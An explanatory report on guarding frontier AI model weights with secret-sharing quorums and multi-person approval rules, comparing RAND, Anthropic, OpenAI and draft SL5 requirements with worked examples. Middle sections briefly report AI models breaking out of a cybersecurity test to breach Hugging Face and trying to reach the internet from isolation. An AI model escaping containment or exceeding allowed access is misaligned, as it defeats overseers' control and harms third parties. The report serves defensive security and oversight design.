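# Institutional Checks on Access to Frontier AI Model Weights and Their Enforcement by Cryptographic Quorums

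## What is a cryptographic quorum, and what would it guard at an AI company?

A cryptographic quorum is a group of people or devices that together hold enough pieces of a secret key to rebuild it. The technique behind it, secret sharing, dates from 1979. Whoever sets up the scheme splits the key into shares, gives them to different holders, and decides which combinations of holders can recover the key. The shares held by any other combination reveal nothing about it. Developers of frontier AI, meaning models that match or surpass the best existing ones, could use such a quorum to guard the file containing a model's weights, so that no employee could open it alone.

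### The weights and their key

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. A frontier model's weights fill terabytes of storage, and most of the developer's spending went into producing them. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, explains why a thief would want them more than the training data or the source code. To reproduce the weights, a rival needs the data, the algorithmic improvements and the computing power that went into training. RAND cites estimates of $78 million in training costs for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To run a stolen copy, a thief needs only computing power and the model's architecture, the structure it had before training began. RAND put the cost of the computing power at under half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words, and the thief may be able to infer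 the architecture from the weights.

A company that serves its model over the internet can also log requests, refuse some and block abusive customers. It can do none of this to a stolen copy on someone else's machines, and it can't recall the copy. Whoever has it can train it further to remove its refusals. By early 2024 RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral. Possible thieves include governments. RAND sorted defences into five security levels, the highest of which should plausibly withstand top-priority operations by the world's most capable cyber institutions. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have begun to write a standard for that level in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*.

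The obvious protection is encryption, which scrambles the file so that only someone with the key, typically a random string of 256 bits, can read it. RAND recommends a best effort at encryption even at its lowest security level. At the next level, it recommends keeping all keys in a key management system, a dedicated service that stores keys and controls their use. Encryption doesn't protect the readable copy used to run the model, but it makes the theft of stored files and backups far less dangerous, because the thief would also need the key.

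Encrypting the weights also concentrates the danger in the key. A 256-bit key fits on a slip of paper, so it is easier to smuggle out of a data centre than a few terabytes of weights. Anyone who controls the key and can reach a copy of the encrypted file has the model. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a guide to protective measures, lists encryption and access controls as protections for weights, and RAND's table of controls combines them in a single item, which calls for encrypting the weights and restricting access to authorised personnel. Encryption is worth little without the access restrictions. Encrypting the key under a second key doesn't help, because somebody must then keep the second key. The cryptographer Adi Shamir made this point in *How to Share a Secret* (1979), which introduced secret sharing, when he wrote that further encryptions "change the problem rather than solve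 it".

A key is most secret when it is kept in a single well-guarded place, but one broken computer or sudden death can then make it permanently inaccessible. Keeping copies in other places solves that problem but gives a thief more places to try. Cutting the key into pieces and giving one to each person has two problems. Losing any piece still damages the whole key, and each piece makes the rest easier to guess. Someone with half of an eight-digit safe combination has ten thousand possibilities left to try, compared with a hundred million for an outsider.

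### How Shamir's scheme splits a key

Shamir began with a textbook puzzle. Eleven scientists want to lock their documents in a cabinet that opens if and only if six or more of them are present. With padlocks, every group of five must lack the key to at least one lock, and each of the other six scientists must have that key. This requires 462 locks, one for every possible group of five, and 252 keys per scientist. Shamir's scheme instead gives each scientist one number, no longer than the secret being protected.

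It rests on a fact from school geometry: two points fix a straight line, while a single point leaves the line free to tilt. Suppose the secret is 7, there are three holders, and any two of them should suffice. The dealer, the person or program that sets up the scheme, calculates modulo 11, keeping only the remainder after division by 11, so that the only numbers in play are 0 to 10. The dealer draws a slope at random from those eleven numbers, say 3, and writes down the line

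f(x) = 7 + 3x (mod 11).

The secret is the height of the line at x = 0. The holders receive its heights at 1, 2 and 3:

- f(1) = 10, so the first holder gets (1, 10);
- f(2) = 13, which leaves remainder 2, so the second holder gets (2, 2);
- f(3) = 16, which leaves remainder 5, so the third holder gets (3, 5).

The first two holders can now combine their shares. Between x = 1 and x = 2 the line goes from 10 to 2, a change of −8, which equals 3 modulo 11, so the slope is 3. Going back one step from x = 1 to x = 0 gives 10 − 3 = 7, the secret. The first and third holders find a change of 5 − 10 = −5, which equals 6 modulo 11, over two steps. That again gives a slope of 3 and a secret of 7.

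The first holder alone knows only that secret plus slope equals 10. That leaves these possibilities:

| If the secret is | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the slope was | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Each candidate secret matches exactly one slope, and the dealer was equally likely to draw any of the eleven slopes, so the share makes no candidate more likely than it was before. The draw has to include zero, because if the dealer rejected a flat line as too revealing, the first holder could rule out 10.

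The same construction works for any k of n holders. The dealer replaces the line with a random polynomial of degree k − 1, which takes k points to determine, and replaces 11 with a prime larger than any possible key (or cuts a long key into blocks). Kalai (2025), in *Lecture 23* of an MIT cryptography course, states that any set of fewer than k shares has the same probability distribution whatever the secret is. Such a set therefore reveals nothing about the key, even to an attacker with unlimited computing power. Few protections in computer security are this strong, but this one covers only what fewer than k shares reveal.

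Shamir recommended setting n = 2k − 1, and the smallest useful case is two out of three. The owner can then lose one share and still recover the key, while a thief who copies one of the remaining two cannot. The dealer can replace the shares without changing the key by drawing a new polynomial that starts from the same secret. A thief who copied one share before the replacement and one after it has points on two different lines and cannot combine them to find the key. Any two old shares still recover the key, however, so the holders have to destroy them.

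### Which groups suffice, and which can refuse

An "any k of n" threshold rule only counts holders, but a company may also care who they are. Suppose it has two security officers and three executives, and wants at least one officer and two executives to approve any release of the key. Cryptographers state such a rule precisely by listing every combination of holders that is allowed to rebuild the secret. This list is called an access structure, and each combination on it is an authorised set. An authorised set is minimal if removing any member would make it insufficient. The example has six minimal authorised sets, since either officer can join any of three pairs of executives. Larger groups that contain one of these bring the total to twelve, out of the 32 possible subsets of five people.

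*Generalized Secret Sharing and Monotone Functions* (Benaloh and Leichter, 1990) showed that secret sharing can enforce any list of this kind that is monotone, meaning that if a group is on the list, every larger group containing it is too. The list must be monotone because when someone joins a group, the original members can always ignore the extra share and recover the secret without it. Benaloh and Leichter found it "hard to imagine a meaningful method" of sharing a secret without this property.

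Monotonicity limits which office rules a split key can express. No arrangement of shares can enforce a rule that two particular people may approve a request only if the person who made it is not with them. Holders also cannot vote against a request. They can withhold their shares, but withholding a share blocks approval only if the others cannot make up an authorised set without it.

A blocking set is a group whose refusal or absence makes approval impossible, because the remaining people cannot rebuild the key. *Secret sharing and duality* (2019) defines the "dual" of an access structure as exactly those sets whose complement is not authorised, which are the blocking sets. Taking the dual twice gives back the original, so a list of who can block contains the same information as a list of who can approve. Under a threshold rule, any n − k + 1 holders can block, which is two people in the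 worked case and six of the eleven scientists.

In the company with two officers and three executives, either both officers together or any two executives can block. One officer alone cannot, because the other can step in. If the company had appointed only one officer, that person would have had a veto, but their illness would have stopped all work. Under any quorum rule, each spare holder whom the company adds for convenience weakens someone's power to refuse. Shamir noted that giving every member a veto can paralyse a group, and that the choice of k and n determines how large a majority must be to act and how large a minority must be to stop it.

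### Procedure, software or a split key

A company can enforce a multi-person rule in three ways, and the practical difference between them is whom the company still has to trust.

The cheapest check is a written procedure, such as a rule that two named people must approve before anyone opens the weights. An administrator who has the password can still open them alone. The company therefore has to trust everyone with technical access to follow the procedure, and whoever reads the logs to notice when someone doesn't.

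Software that checks for approvals before it acts removes much of that exposure. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) describes such a design, which the company was then putting in place. Nobody has standing access to critical systems, and an employee who needs access must ask a coworker for it, for a limited time and with a business justification. RAND also recommends enforcing security policies through code rather than manual compliance, from its third security level upwards. An ordinary employee can then no longer skip the second person. But the key still exists in one piece behind the software, and an approval is only an entry in the software's records. Someone who can change the program, edit the list of approvers or take over a coworker's account can fake the approval or bypass it. RAND's catalogue of attacks includes exploiting flaws in the access control system's code, badly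 configured policies, less secure spare copies of the data and alternative ways to log in. The company now has to trust the few people who build and run the software instead of the many who use it.

When a key is split, no complete copy exists between uses, so the few people who control access have no whole key to release. An administrator who rewrites every access rule in the company still has at most one share. The company must still trust other people and machines. The dealer who split the key saw all of it and must have erased it. Refinements of secret sharing let holders check that their shares are consistent, but no calculation can prove that the dealer kept no copy. The machine on which a quorum combines its shares also briefly holds the whole key. In Shamir's example of a company whose executives sign cheques this way, the signing device must destroy its temporary copy after each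 signature. Someone must also make sure that no unencrypted copy of the weights remains on a forgotten server, since a thief who found one would not need the key. Above all, the company has to trust the holders, because any authorised set of them can meet in private and reconstruct the key on their own machine.

A split key is thus the hardest of the three for one insider to get around, but it also records the least about the decision. Software can require a reason, show the request to the approver and log a refusal. Shamir's scheme only computes a number from the shares, so (1, 10) and (2, 2) yield 7 whether the second holder spent a day studying the request, agreed as a favour to a friend, sold the share or gave it up under threat. *Traceable Secret Sharing Schemes for General Access Structures* (Farràs and Guiot, 2025) presents schemes that help to identify holders who sell their shares.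 In the model it extends, corrupt holders make a box that rebuilds the secret for anyone who supplies enough further shares, and an investigator tries to trace the box to at least one of those holders. This tracing does not show whether an honest holder understood the request.

People who write a rule that two or three colleagues must approve access to a model usually want each approver to know what the request is for, be able to recognise a bad one, and be free to refuse it. Shamir thought threshold schemes ideal for "mutually suspicious individuals with conflicting interests", a description that may not fit colleagues who report to the same chief executive. A quorum tests only whether the participants possess enough shares. How much informed and independent judgment can a company keep when it enforces its rule this way?

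## Which multi-person rules do AI developers and security standards set today?

A quorum can preserve only as much judgment as the original rule required, so the wording and subject of the rules matter before any cryptography is applied. Companies use "approval" for three separate decisions: whether a person or program may access the weights, whether the company may deploy a model, and whether it may change its own policies. Only the access decision involves the key directly. A safety reviewer who thinks a model is unfit for release may have no say over an engineer's request to copy the weights, and the security officer who approves that request has not judged whether the model is safe to release.

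### Access to the weights

In July 2023, Anthropic called for "two-party control", which would involve a second person in every system that develops, trains, hosts or deploys frontier models. It cited vaults that open only with two people's keys, and review by several parties in manufacturing, medicine, food and finance. It wrote that major technology companies already worked this way and that small AI labs could too. Anthropic also suggested that governments make the practice a condition of their contracts with AI companies and cloud providers. Because many developers rent their computers from American cloud providers, it expected such a condition to work much like regulation of the whole market.

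Anthropic's design required a business reason, which gave the approving coworker a basis for judging the request. But Anthropic didn't specify the approver's office, team or seniority, so an immediate colleague could approve a request just as the head of security could. The post dates from 2023, so it may not reflect what the company requires now.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), its policy for assessing severe risks from its models, includes security practices for models with "High" capability, meaning those that could significantly increase existing risks of severe harm. OpenAI commits to limiting access by job function and separation of duty, which divides a sensitive task so that no one person can complete it. Access "may require additional approvals", while changes to critical infrastructure "should undergo multi-person approval and review". OpenAI therefore sets a firmer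 rule for changing the systems around the weights than for accessing the weights themselves. This is partly reasonable, because an administrator who can change the approval software unnoticed can bypass the approval requirement.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* comes closer to a rule about weights. OpenAI wrote it to meet the requirements of frontier AI laws, including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, and to summarise publicly the safety and security framework it maintains under the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. To protect unreleased weights, OpenAI lists encryption, continuous monitoring and access controls such as "multi-party approval", multi-factor authentication and detailed logging. It does not specify how many parties must approve, who they are, or which acts need their approval. For staff who reach the parameters through an interface,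 OpenAI lists authorisation, regular reviews, rate limits and monitoring, but not a second approver. It describes the whole list as non-exhaustive, so it may still require one.

OpenAI tightened its practice in the summer of 2026, after its models broke out of an internal cybersecurity test and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI reduced standing privileges in its research environments. This was a step towards the arrangement Anthropic described in 2023, in which nobody has standing privileges. OpenAI also paused research-cluster jobs in which frontier models could execute code or use internet-connected tools, and it assessed each job before letting it resume. Those approvals applied to programs, which rules about which people may have access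 don't cover. A training run, for example, continually reads and changes the weights without any employee opening the file.

OpenAI describes a two-party arrangement for AI agents, in which a human would have to approve an agent's actions, either always or when a monitoring model raises an alarm. It lists this as a possible safeguard against a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend. To assess such oversight, it suggests studies showing that reviewers with the relevant expertise reliably understand the alarms and act on them before significant harm occurs. The same kind of study would suit colleagues who approve one another's access to weights. A company could mix bad requests in with ordinary ones and count how many the approvers refuse.

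### A custodian in every pair

The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues contains a more specific rule. The SL5 Task Force, the non-profit group that produced the standard, wants developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach RAND's highest security level within six months of deciding to. Version 0.1 appeared in March 2026 and is not binding. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to it, though the task force notes that contributors don't necessarily endorse everything in it.

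The draft builds on a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), many of which contain blanks for each organisation to fill in. Control AC-3(2) requires dual authorization, NIST's term for a two-person rule, for whatever privileged commands or other actions the organisation chooses. Thiergart and colleagues keep that freedom but ask companies to emphasise operations on "covered models" and on the cryptographic keys that protect them. Each company also sets the capability threshold above which a model counts as covered. A company could therefore comply with the control and still leave an important model or command outside the two-person rule.

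The draft adds a requirement to NIST's control about who takes part. It sorts all positions into five sensitivity levels, from ordinary corporate access to custody of the weights, and requires at least one custodian to join the dual authorization of any weight operation. Suppose a company has three custodians and seven other people who may approve such operations. The rule excludes 21 of the 45 possible pairs because they contain no custodian. The three custodians can block any operation by refusing together, but the other seven can't, because two custodians are enough to authorize it. A company that wanted its safety team to have a veto would have to add that rule separately.

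Custodians go through the deepest vetting. They fill in a disclosure form modelled on the one the US government uses for security clearances, and the company interviews them and their referees. It screens them again every 13 months, compared with every 18 months at the lowest level. Thiergart and colleagues still doubt that a private company can vet people well enough to counter a state operation comparable to 1,000 skilled people working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. They therefore see dual authorization as particularly important. It is only a partial remedy, since the second person has usually passed the same vetting as the first, and a state that can place one agent may be able to place two.

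AC-3(2) is less strict in other respects. Anthropic's 2023 design required a reason for each request, but AC-3(2) requires only that two authorised people approve. They can work on the same team and have the same manager. An engineer's request could therefore satisfy the rule with the approval of a custodian who has the same manager and has seen no explanation. A company could choose to require a stated reason and approvers from separate teams with different managers.

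NIST advises organisations to "consider rotating dual authorization duties" to reduce the risk of collusion. It also advises them to weigh the danger of waiting for a second person "when immediate responses are necessary to ensure public and environmental safety". Thiergart and colleagues repeat this advice but do not add a rotation schedule or an emergency procedure to the control.

Requiring two approvals may cause fewer problems in emergencies for model weights than for industrial machinery, because the urgent step will often be to cut off access, and a company can allow that without two approvals. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI already expects its safety, security and research teams to pause activity after a monitoring alert about a likely violation of a critical security boundary, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Restoring a model from an encrypted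 backup after an outage is a harder case, because the company needs the key quickly and an absent custodian prolongs the outage.

### Two people in the room

Thiergart and colleagues set a separate two-person rule for the places where companies store or process protected information, which they call Red Zones. At least two authorised people must be present at all times. Only people with custodian clearance may enter unescorted. A custodian must accompany everyone else throughout, including suppliers and staff one clearance level below, and the company must log what these visitors do. At the entrances, two sets of interlocking doors prevent anyone from slipping in behind a colleague.

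Requiring people to be present and requiring approval guard against different acts. Someone in the room can see a colleague plug a drive into a server but may learn little from watching them type, while an approval system can block the typed command but may not detect the drive. Both safeguards matter when a company moves a whole model. Under the draft, systems with direct access to the weights sit in isolated enclaves, and a physical limit on bandwidth keeps large files from leaving over the network. Transfers above the limit have to travel on encrypted media. People in the room can see the drive leave, and whoever controls the key decides whether the recipient can read the data.

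The draft uses the same clearance for entering these rooms and for joining weight operations, so a company with large data centres needs either many custodians or a great deal of escorting. Clearing more custodians to keep the buildings running weakens the quorum, because a requester then has more people to choose from when looking for an approver who will go along with the request. The company could avoid this by letting only some of the cleared people approve weight operations.

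RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) offers a nearer target for companies that cannot yet build to this standard. It turns the middle of the five levels in RAND's 2024 report into a framework of 262 controls, adapted from the same NIST catalogue. The framework addresses organised cybercrime and insiders, and its controls counter 31 methods of attack that RAND considered highly feasible. RAND designed it so that a company could put it in place step by step within six to twelve months. The SL5 draft concentrates on measures that companies must plan years ahead, such as shielded buildings and new security features in chips. Companies can require a second approver without waiting for either.

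### Split keys in the published rules

Thiergart and colleagues let a company enforce dual authorization with either "cryptographic split-knowledge mechanisms", such as a split key, or "multi-party authorization workflows", such as approval software. A company could therefore comply fully with AC-3(2) while storing its key in one piece and using approval software to control access to it.

Neither Anthropic's 2023 post nor OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes a cryptographic quorum over weights. Anthropic's post does not mention splitting a key. OpenAI's framework refers to "multi-party approval" without specifying whether an approver contributes a share of a key or clicks a button. Neither document lists share holders, gives a threshold or specifies who would deal the shares.

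This is weak evidence about what the companies do. A developer has a good reason to keep such an arrangement secret, because a thief could use a list of share holders to choose whom to bribe or threaten. But the developer could publish the rule without the names, for example that releasing the key requires one security officer and two executives who report to different people. Outsiders could then at least judge whether the rule gives anyone an independent veto.

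RBC-Ukraine's *ИИ может взломать систему изнутри* ("AI can break into the system from inside"), an October 2026 article that cites OpenAI, reports that one of the company's models tried to reach the internet from an isolated environment that September. OpenAI then suspended training of its most powerful models. It also temporarily isolated an internal prototype, encrypted its weights and restricted access to it. During that time, whoever had the key could decide whether anyone used the prototype. The article does not name the key's holders, and the encryption alone doesn't show whether lifting the restriction took one person or several.

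### Approval to deploy a model

OpenAI has published far more about deployment than about access. Under the OpenAI framework of 2025, staff test a model and submit a report on its capabilities to an internal Safety Advisory Group, which judges whether the model has crossed a risk threshold. For a model that has, staff write a second report that sets out how the deployment could lead to severe harm, how well the safeguards work against each route, and what risk remains. The group can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence about the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose stronger ones or different conditions. The powers that follow are unequal:

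| Body | Role in a deployment |
|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group | Assesses the evidence and makes a recommendation |
| OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates | Makes the final decision and may accept remaining risks |
| Safety and Security Committee of the board | Can review decisions and require reports |
| Board of directors | May reverse a decision or order a different course |

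Only one person, the chief executive or a designee, has to agree. OpenAI states that its leadership can decide without the advisory group's participation, and that the group has no power to "filibuster". If a split key enforced this procedure, the chief executive or the designee would each be an authorised set alone, and no share held by the advisory group would be needed. The leadership also appoints the group's chair and members, and can reappoint members after their one-year terms.

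The advisory group has information that an approver of access may lack. It receives written evidence, can ask for deeper tests and can consult outside experts. OpenAI promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can request a summary of its recommendation, subject to limits for highly sensitive information. If the chief executive overrules the group, colleagues may therefore see what it recommended.

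The board can do more, but it is less directly involved. In 2024, OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices* reported that the committee and the board had reviewed the safety assessment for the release of the o1 model and would keep receiving reports on later models. The board's power to reverse decisions works reasonably well for a model that runs on the company's own servers, since OpenAI can switch it off. It would help much less after a decision to release a key, because the board can't recall a copy of the decrypted weights.

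OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, extends the reviews across a model's life. A model must pass a safety review at each of three stages. In research, OpenAI contains models in sandboxes. In internal deployment, it tests their alignment and monitors them closely. In external deployment, it also has to guard against misuse by customers. The board's committee oversees the results, which OpenAI "may" take to the Safety Advisory Group. That wording leaves open which results the group sees.

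Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model with "Critical" capability, one that could open up a new kind of route to severe harm, needs sufficient safeguards during development as well as before deployment. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated a model Critical for the first time, because it could find and exploit security flaws without a person guiding each step. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the part of training in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration. If it became a requirement, people who approve access to weights for training could ask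 to see the same document instead of relying only on a colleague's word.

### Changing the rules

Again, only a few people must agree to a change of policy. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group reviews a proposed change and makes a recommendation, which then goes through the same procedure as a deployment. The chief executive or a designee decides whether to change the procedure that governs their own decisions, and the board may reverse that decision. OpenAI promises to review the framework at least once a year. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a larger revision was under way in August.

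The advisory group, the chief information security officer, the general counsel and several other executives may each propose changes to the OpenAI *Frontier Governance Framework*. The legal department oversees the process and determines which updates the framework needs. OpenAI then presents material changes "for oversight" to the Safety and Security Committee and to the board of its Irish subsidiary, which is responsible for compliance with the European code. The framework does not require either body's consent. OpenAI promises to publish material changes, with its reasons, within 30 days of making them, so outsiders can object only afterwards.

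That publication duty would not cover changes in who approves access to weights. The framework mentions "multi-party approval" without naming the parties, so OpenAI could replace all of them, or reduce their number from, say, five to two, without changing the framework's text.

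## How does an approval rule become a quorum, and what is lost?

A company can promise "multi-party approval" without naming the parties, but the dealer who splits a key must know who will hold the shares and which combinations of holders suffice. The company therefore has to settle questions that a written policy can leave vague, such as whether a security officer who becomes an executive still counts as an officer. The shares cannot encode anything else in the rule, such as requirements about reasons, timing or conflicts of interest, so the company must implement those by other means or do without them.

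### Ranks and teams

The papers that founded the field took many of their examples from organisations. Shamir imagined a company that signs its cheques with a secret digital key. Giving every executive a copy makes signing easy, but any one of them could then commit fraud. The key is safe if all the executives must take part, but then they have to assemble for every payment. The standard solution was to require at least three signatures, and a threshold scheme can enforce the same rule by letting any three executives sign together. Each executive carries a magnetic card with one share of the key on it, so a dishonest one needs two accomplices to forge a cheque.

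Shamir allowed for rank by giving the president three shares, each vice-president two and every other executive one. With a threshold of three shares, a cheque needs three executives, or a vice-president and one other executive, or the president alone. But the president can't stop a cheque that three other executives want to sign. A company that reserves a place for a safety reviewer usually wants someone who can stop a request but can't approve it alone. To achieve that with extra shares, the company must also raise the threshold until the others can't reach it without the reviewer.

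*How to (Really) Share a Secret* (Simmons 1990) lists what practical applications would need beyond a simple count of participants. One example is a treaty under which two members of a Russian team and two members of an American team must agree before an action goes ahead, so extra Russians can't replace a missing American. Another is a bank vault that either two vice-presidents or three senior tellers can open. The bank could set up a separate scheme for each rank, but then one vice-president and two tellers couldn't open the vault together, which Simmons thought would probably be unacceptable. He also disliked Shamir's extra shares because they give the most senior people the most secret information to protect, so that in Shamir's company a thief would need to copy only the president's card.

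Ito, Saito and Nishizeki proved in *Multiple assignment scheme for sharing secret* (1993) that a dealer can enforce any monotone rule by giving each holder one or more shares of an ordinary threshold scheme. Benaloh and Leichter pointed out that, in the worst case, the number of shares each person must hold roughly doubles with every additional holder. That would be impractical for a parliament, but it hardly matters for half a dozen officers and executives. Cryptography can therefore enforce almost any rule a company is likely to write about who must take part.

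### One security officer plus two executives

Suppose a company has two security officers, O₁ and O₂, and four executives, E₁ to E₄. It wants at least one officer and at least two executives to approve any release of the key. With ∨ for "or", ∧ for "and" and T₂ for "at least two of", the rule is

(O₁ ∨ O₂) ∧ T₂(E₁, E₂, E₃, E₄).

Benaloh and Leichter showed how to read such a formula as instructions for splitting a key. At an "and", the dealer splits the value into random parts that add up to it. At an "or", the dealer copies the value to each side. At an "at least k of", the dealer uses Shamir's scheme. Take the key 7 and arithmetic modulo 11, as in the earlier example:

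1. The dealer draws 4 at random as the first part. The second part must be 3, because 4 + 3 = 7.
2. The dealer gives a copy of the 4 to each officer.
3. The dealer shares the 3 among the executives so that any two can recover it. With a random slope of 5, the line is g(x) = 3 + 5x (mod 11), and the four executives receive (1, 8), (2, 2), (3, 7) and (4, 1).

Suppose the second officer and executives E₁ and E₃ approve a request. The executives' line goes from 8 at x = 1 to 7 at x = 3, a change of −1, which equals 10 modulo 11. Dividing by the two steps gives a slope of 5, so the line's value at x = 0 is 8 − 5 = 3. Adding the officer's 4 gives the key, 7.

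All four executives together can work out that the second part is 3, but the first part, and therefore the key, could still be any of the eleven numbers. The two officers can't narrow down the key either, even with one executive's help, because one point on the executives' line fits every possible second part.

The rule has 12 minimal authorised sets, since either officer can join any of the six pairs of executives. Including the larger groups that contain one of these sets, 33 of the 64 subsets of the six people can rebuild the key. Each minimal blocking set consists of either both officers or any three executives.

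The method of Ito and colleagues starts from the blocking sets instead. The five minimal ones here are the pair of officers and the four possible trios of executives. The dealer splits the key into five numbers that add up to it, one for each blocking set, and gives every member of a set a copy of that set's number. Each officer then holds one number and each executive three, so the company has 14 numbers to protect, compared with six under Benaloh and Leichter's method. Both methods admit the same groups, but Ito and colleagues' method shows clearly why a blocking set can refuse, since its members hold every copy of a number needed to rebuild the key.

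### Why counting people isn't enough

A simpler rule would let any three of the six people release the key, but the original rule forbids eight of the 20 possible trios. Four of the eight contain both officers and only one executive. The other four contain no officer, so three executives could open the weights without telling anyone in security.

Raising the threshold to four doesn't fix this, because the four executives can still act without an officer. Five is the lowest threshold that guarantees an officer is involved, but then any two people can block a release, and every request needs five approvals instead of three.

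Weighting the shares by rank does not help either. If the company had only one officer, it could give that officer three shares, give each executive one, and set the threshold at five. The officer and two executives would then meet the threshold, while the four executives together would have only four shares. But if a second officer also has three shares, the scheme fails because the two officers have six shares and need no executive.

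No other choice of weights works either, by an argument close to the one Benaloh and Leichter used for the rule "A and B, or C and D". The weights of one officer, E₁ and E₂ must add up to at least the threshold, and so must the weights of the other officer, E₃ and E₄. The six weights therefore total at least twice the threshold. But the two officers' weights must total less than the threshold, and so must the four executives' weights, so all six total less than twice the threshold, which is a contradiction. A company that wants this rule has to nest one split inside another, as in the worked example, and should check that its key management system can do so.

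The holders also can't confirm the rule from their shares. An officer whose share is the number 4 can't tell from it whether the dealer also gave the executives a copy. In *A Protocol to Set Up Shared Secret Schemes*, Ingemarsson and Simmons called the schemes of their time "autocratic" because each depended on one person or device that all participants trusted unconditionally, and they proposed a protocol for setting up a scheme without such a party. At an AI company, the choice of dealer is part of the rule. If the executives' own staff deal the shares, the officers have only that staff's word that they hold a veto.

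### A seat for the safety team

A company may reserve a place for a team instead of naming officers, as the SL5 draft does for custodians. Suppose someone from a five-person safety team must join two executives in every approval. The dealer can give all five members a copy of the first part of the key and share the second part among the executives as before. Nobody can then release the key without a member of the safety team, but the requester needs only one of the five and can choose whom to ask.

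Under that choice, any one of the five members can approve a request for the whole team, even if the other four would refuse it. Suppose each member would wrongly approve a particular bad request with probability 0.1, independently of the others. All five would refuse it with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%, so a persistent requester would find an approver in the remaining 41% of cases. A single reviewer would approve it in only 10% of cases, so adding four equally careful people roughly quadruples the failure rate.

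The company can require more approvals from the team by splitting the first part of the key into shares instead of giving each member a copy. If two of the five must agree, a requester who fools exactly one member also fails. The probability of fooling exactly one is 5 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴, or 33%, so the requester's chance of success falls to about 8%. Requiring a third approval cuts that chance by another factor of about nine.

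| Safety-team approvals required | Chance that the bad request gets through | Members who must refuse to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| One | 41% | All five |
| Two | 8.1% | Any four |
| Three | 0.9% | Any three |

The 0.1 is only an illustration, and the assumption that members judge independently is more doubtful. If they all read the same misleading briefing, it may fool all of them or none. In that extreme case, the bad request gets through 10% of the time whether the company requires one approval, two or three. That is better than under independent judgment for a company that requires one approval, and much worse for one that requires three. Requiring a second or third approval helps only to the extent that members judge independently.

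Another remedy is to stop the requester from choosing the reviewers. David Clark and David Wilson, who set out a model of commercial computer security in 1987, suggested picking the people for an operation at random, so that any plan to collude would succeed only by chance. *Separation of Duty in Role-Based Environments* (Simon and Zurko, 1997) includes the idea in its survey of earlier work. In the example, one randomly chosen reviewer would wrongly approve in 10% of cases, and two who must both agree would do so in 1%. Requiring two random reviewers is about as good as requiring any three of the five, and it needs one fewer reviewer.

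A split key can't enforce the draw, however, because the shares of the members who were not chosen work just as well. Nash and Poland studied a commercial security device that did limit approvals to people chosen for the day. Each day, one or two authorising officers from each of two separate groups were on duty, and every transaction needed approval from one duty officer in each group. Whether such a rota stops a requester from seeking out the approvers most likely to agree depends on who draws it up. A manager chose the duty officers for this device, and so had influence over every approval without being one of the approvers.

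### How much power does a veto confer?

Blocking sets show who can stop a request but not how much each holder matters. Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik devised a standard measure of this, a power index for committees, in the 1950s. Suppose approval requires the only officer and at least two of four executives. All five are willing to approve, and they enter a room one at a time in random order. The person whose arrival first completes an authorised set gets the credit. A holder's index is the proportion of possible orders in which that holder gets the credit.

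The officer completes the set when arriving third, fourth or fifth, because at least two executives are already in the room. Each of the five places is equally likely, so the officer's index is 3/5, or 0.6. An executive completes the set in the other orders, so the four executives share the remaining 0.4 equally, at 0.1 each.

Hiring a second officer changes these figures substantially. With six people, an officer completes the set only if the first two arrivals are both executives, which happens with probability 4/6 × 3/5 = 0.4. Each officer therefore has a probability of 0.2 of completing the set.

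| Rule | Index of each officer | Index of each executive |
|---|---|---|
| The only officer, with two of four executives | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Either of two officers, with two of four executives | 0.2 | 0.15 |
| Any three of the six | 0.167 | 0.167 |

Adding a spare officer cuts the first officer's formal power by two-thirds and the security office's total power by a third. An officer scores only slightly higher under the second rule than under plain counting, even though plain counting lets the executives exclude both officers. Because the index averages over every order of arrival, it reveals little about the case that worries a security office, where the executives have already agreed among themselves.

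The index also treats the holders as deciding independently. Suppose the chief executive is one of the four executives and the other three always follow the chief executive's decision. The chief executive and the single officer are then the only independent parties, and both must agree, so each has an index of 0.5. The chief executive's index has risen from 0.1 and the officer's has fallen from 0.6, although the shares have not changed. If the officer does the same as the other three executives, the chief executive alone decides.

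Real power also depends on the order in which people hear of a request. The index gives the officer the same credit for arriving last as for arriving third, but in a real company it may be hardest to refuse when arriving last, after all four executives have approved. A group can also have influence without holding a share. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group would have an index of zero over deployments because the leadership can decide without it, but a critical assessment from the group may still change the leadership's mind.

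### Separation of duty covers more than the key

Computer security had a principle for this before secret sharing existed. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder recommended in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* a lock that needs two keys over one that needs a single key, and credited the observation to Roger Needham. They explain, in a passage Shostack quotes in *Star Wars and Separation of Privilege*, that once the lock is shut, the keys can be kept apart, with different programs, organisations or individuals responsible for them. No single accident, deception or breach of trust is then enough to compromise the protected information. Splitting a key keeps the two halves apart, but whether different people are really responsible for them depends on how the company is organised.

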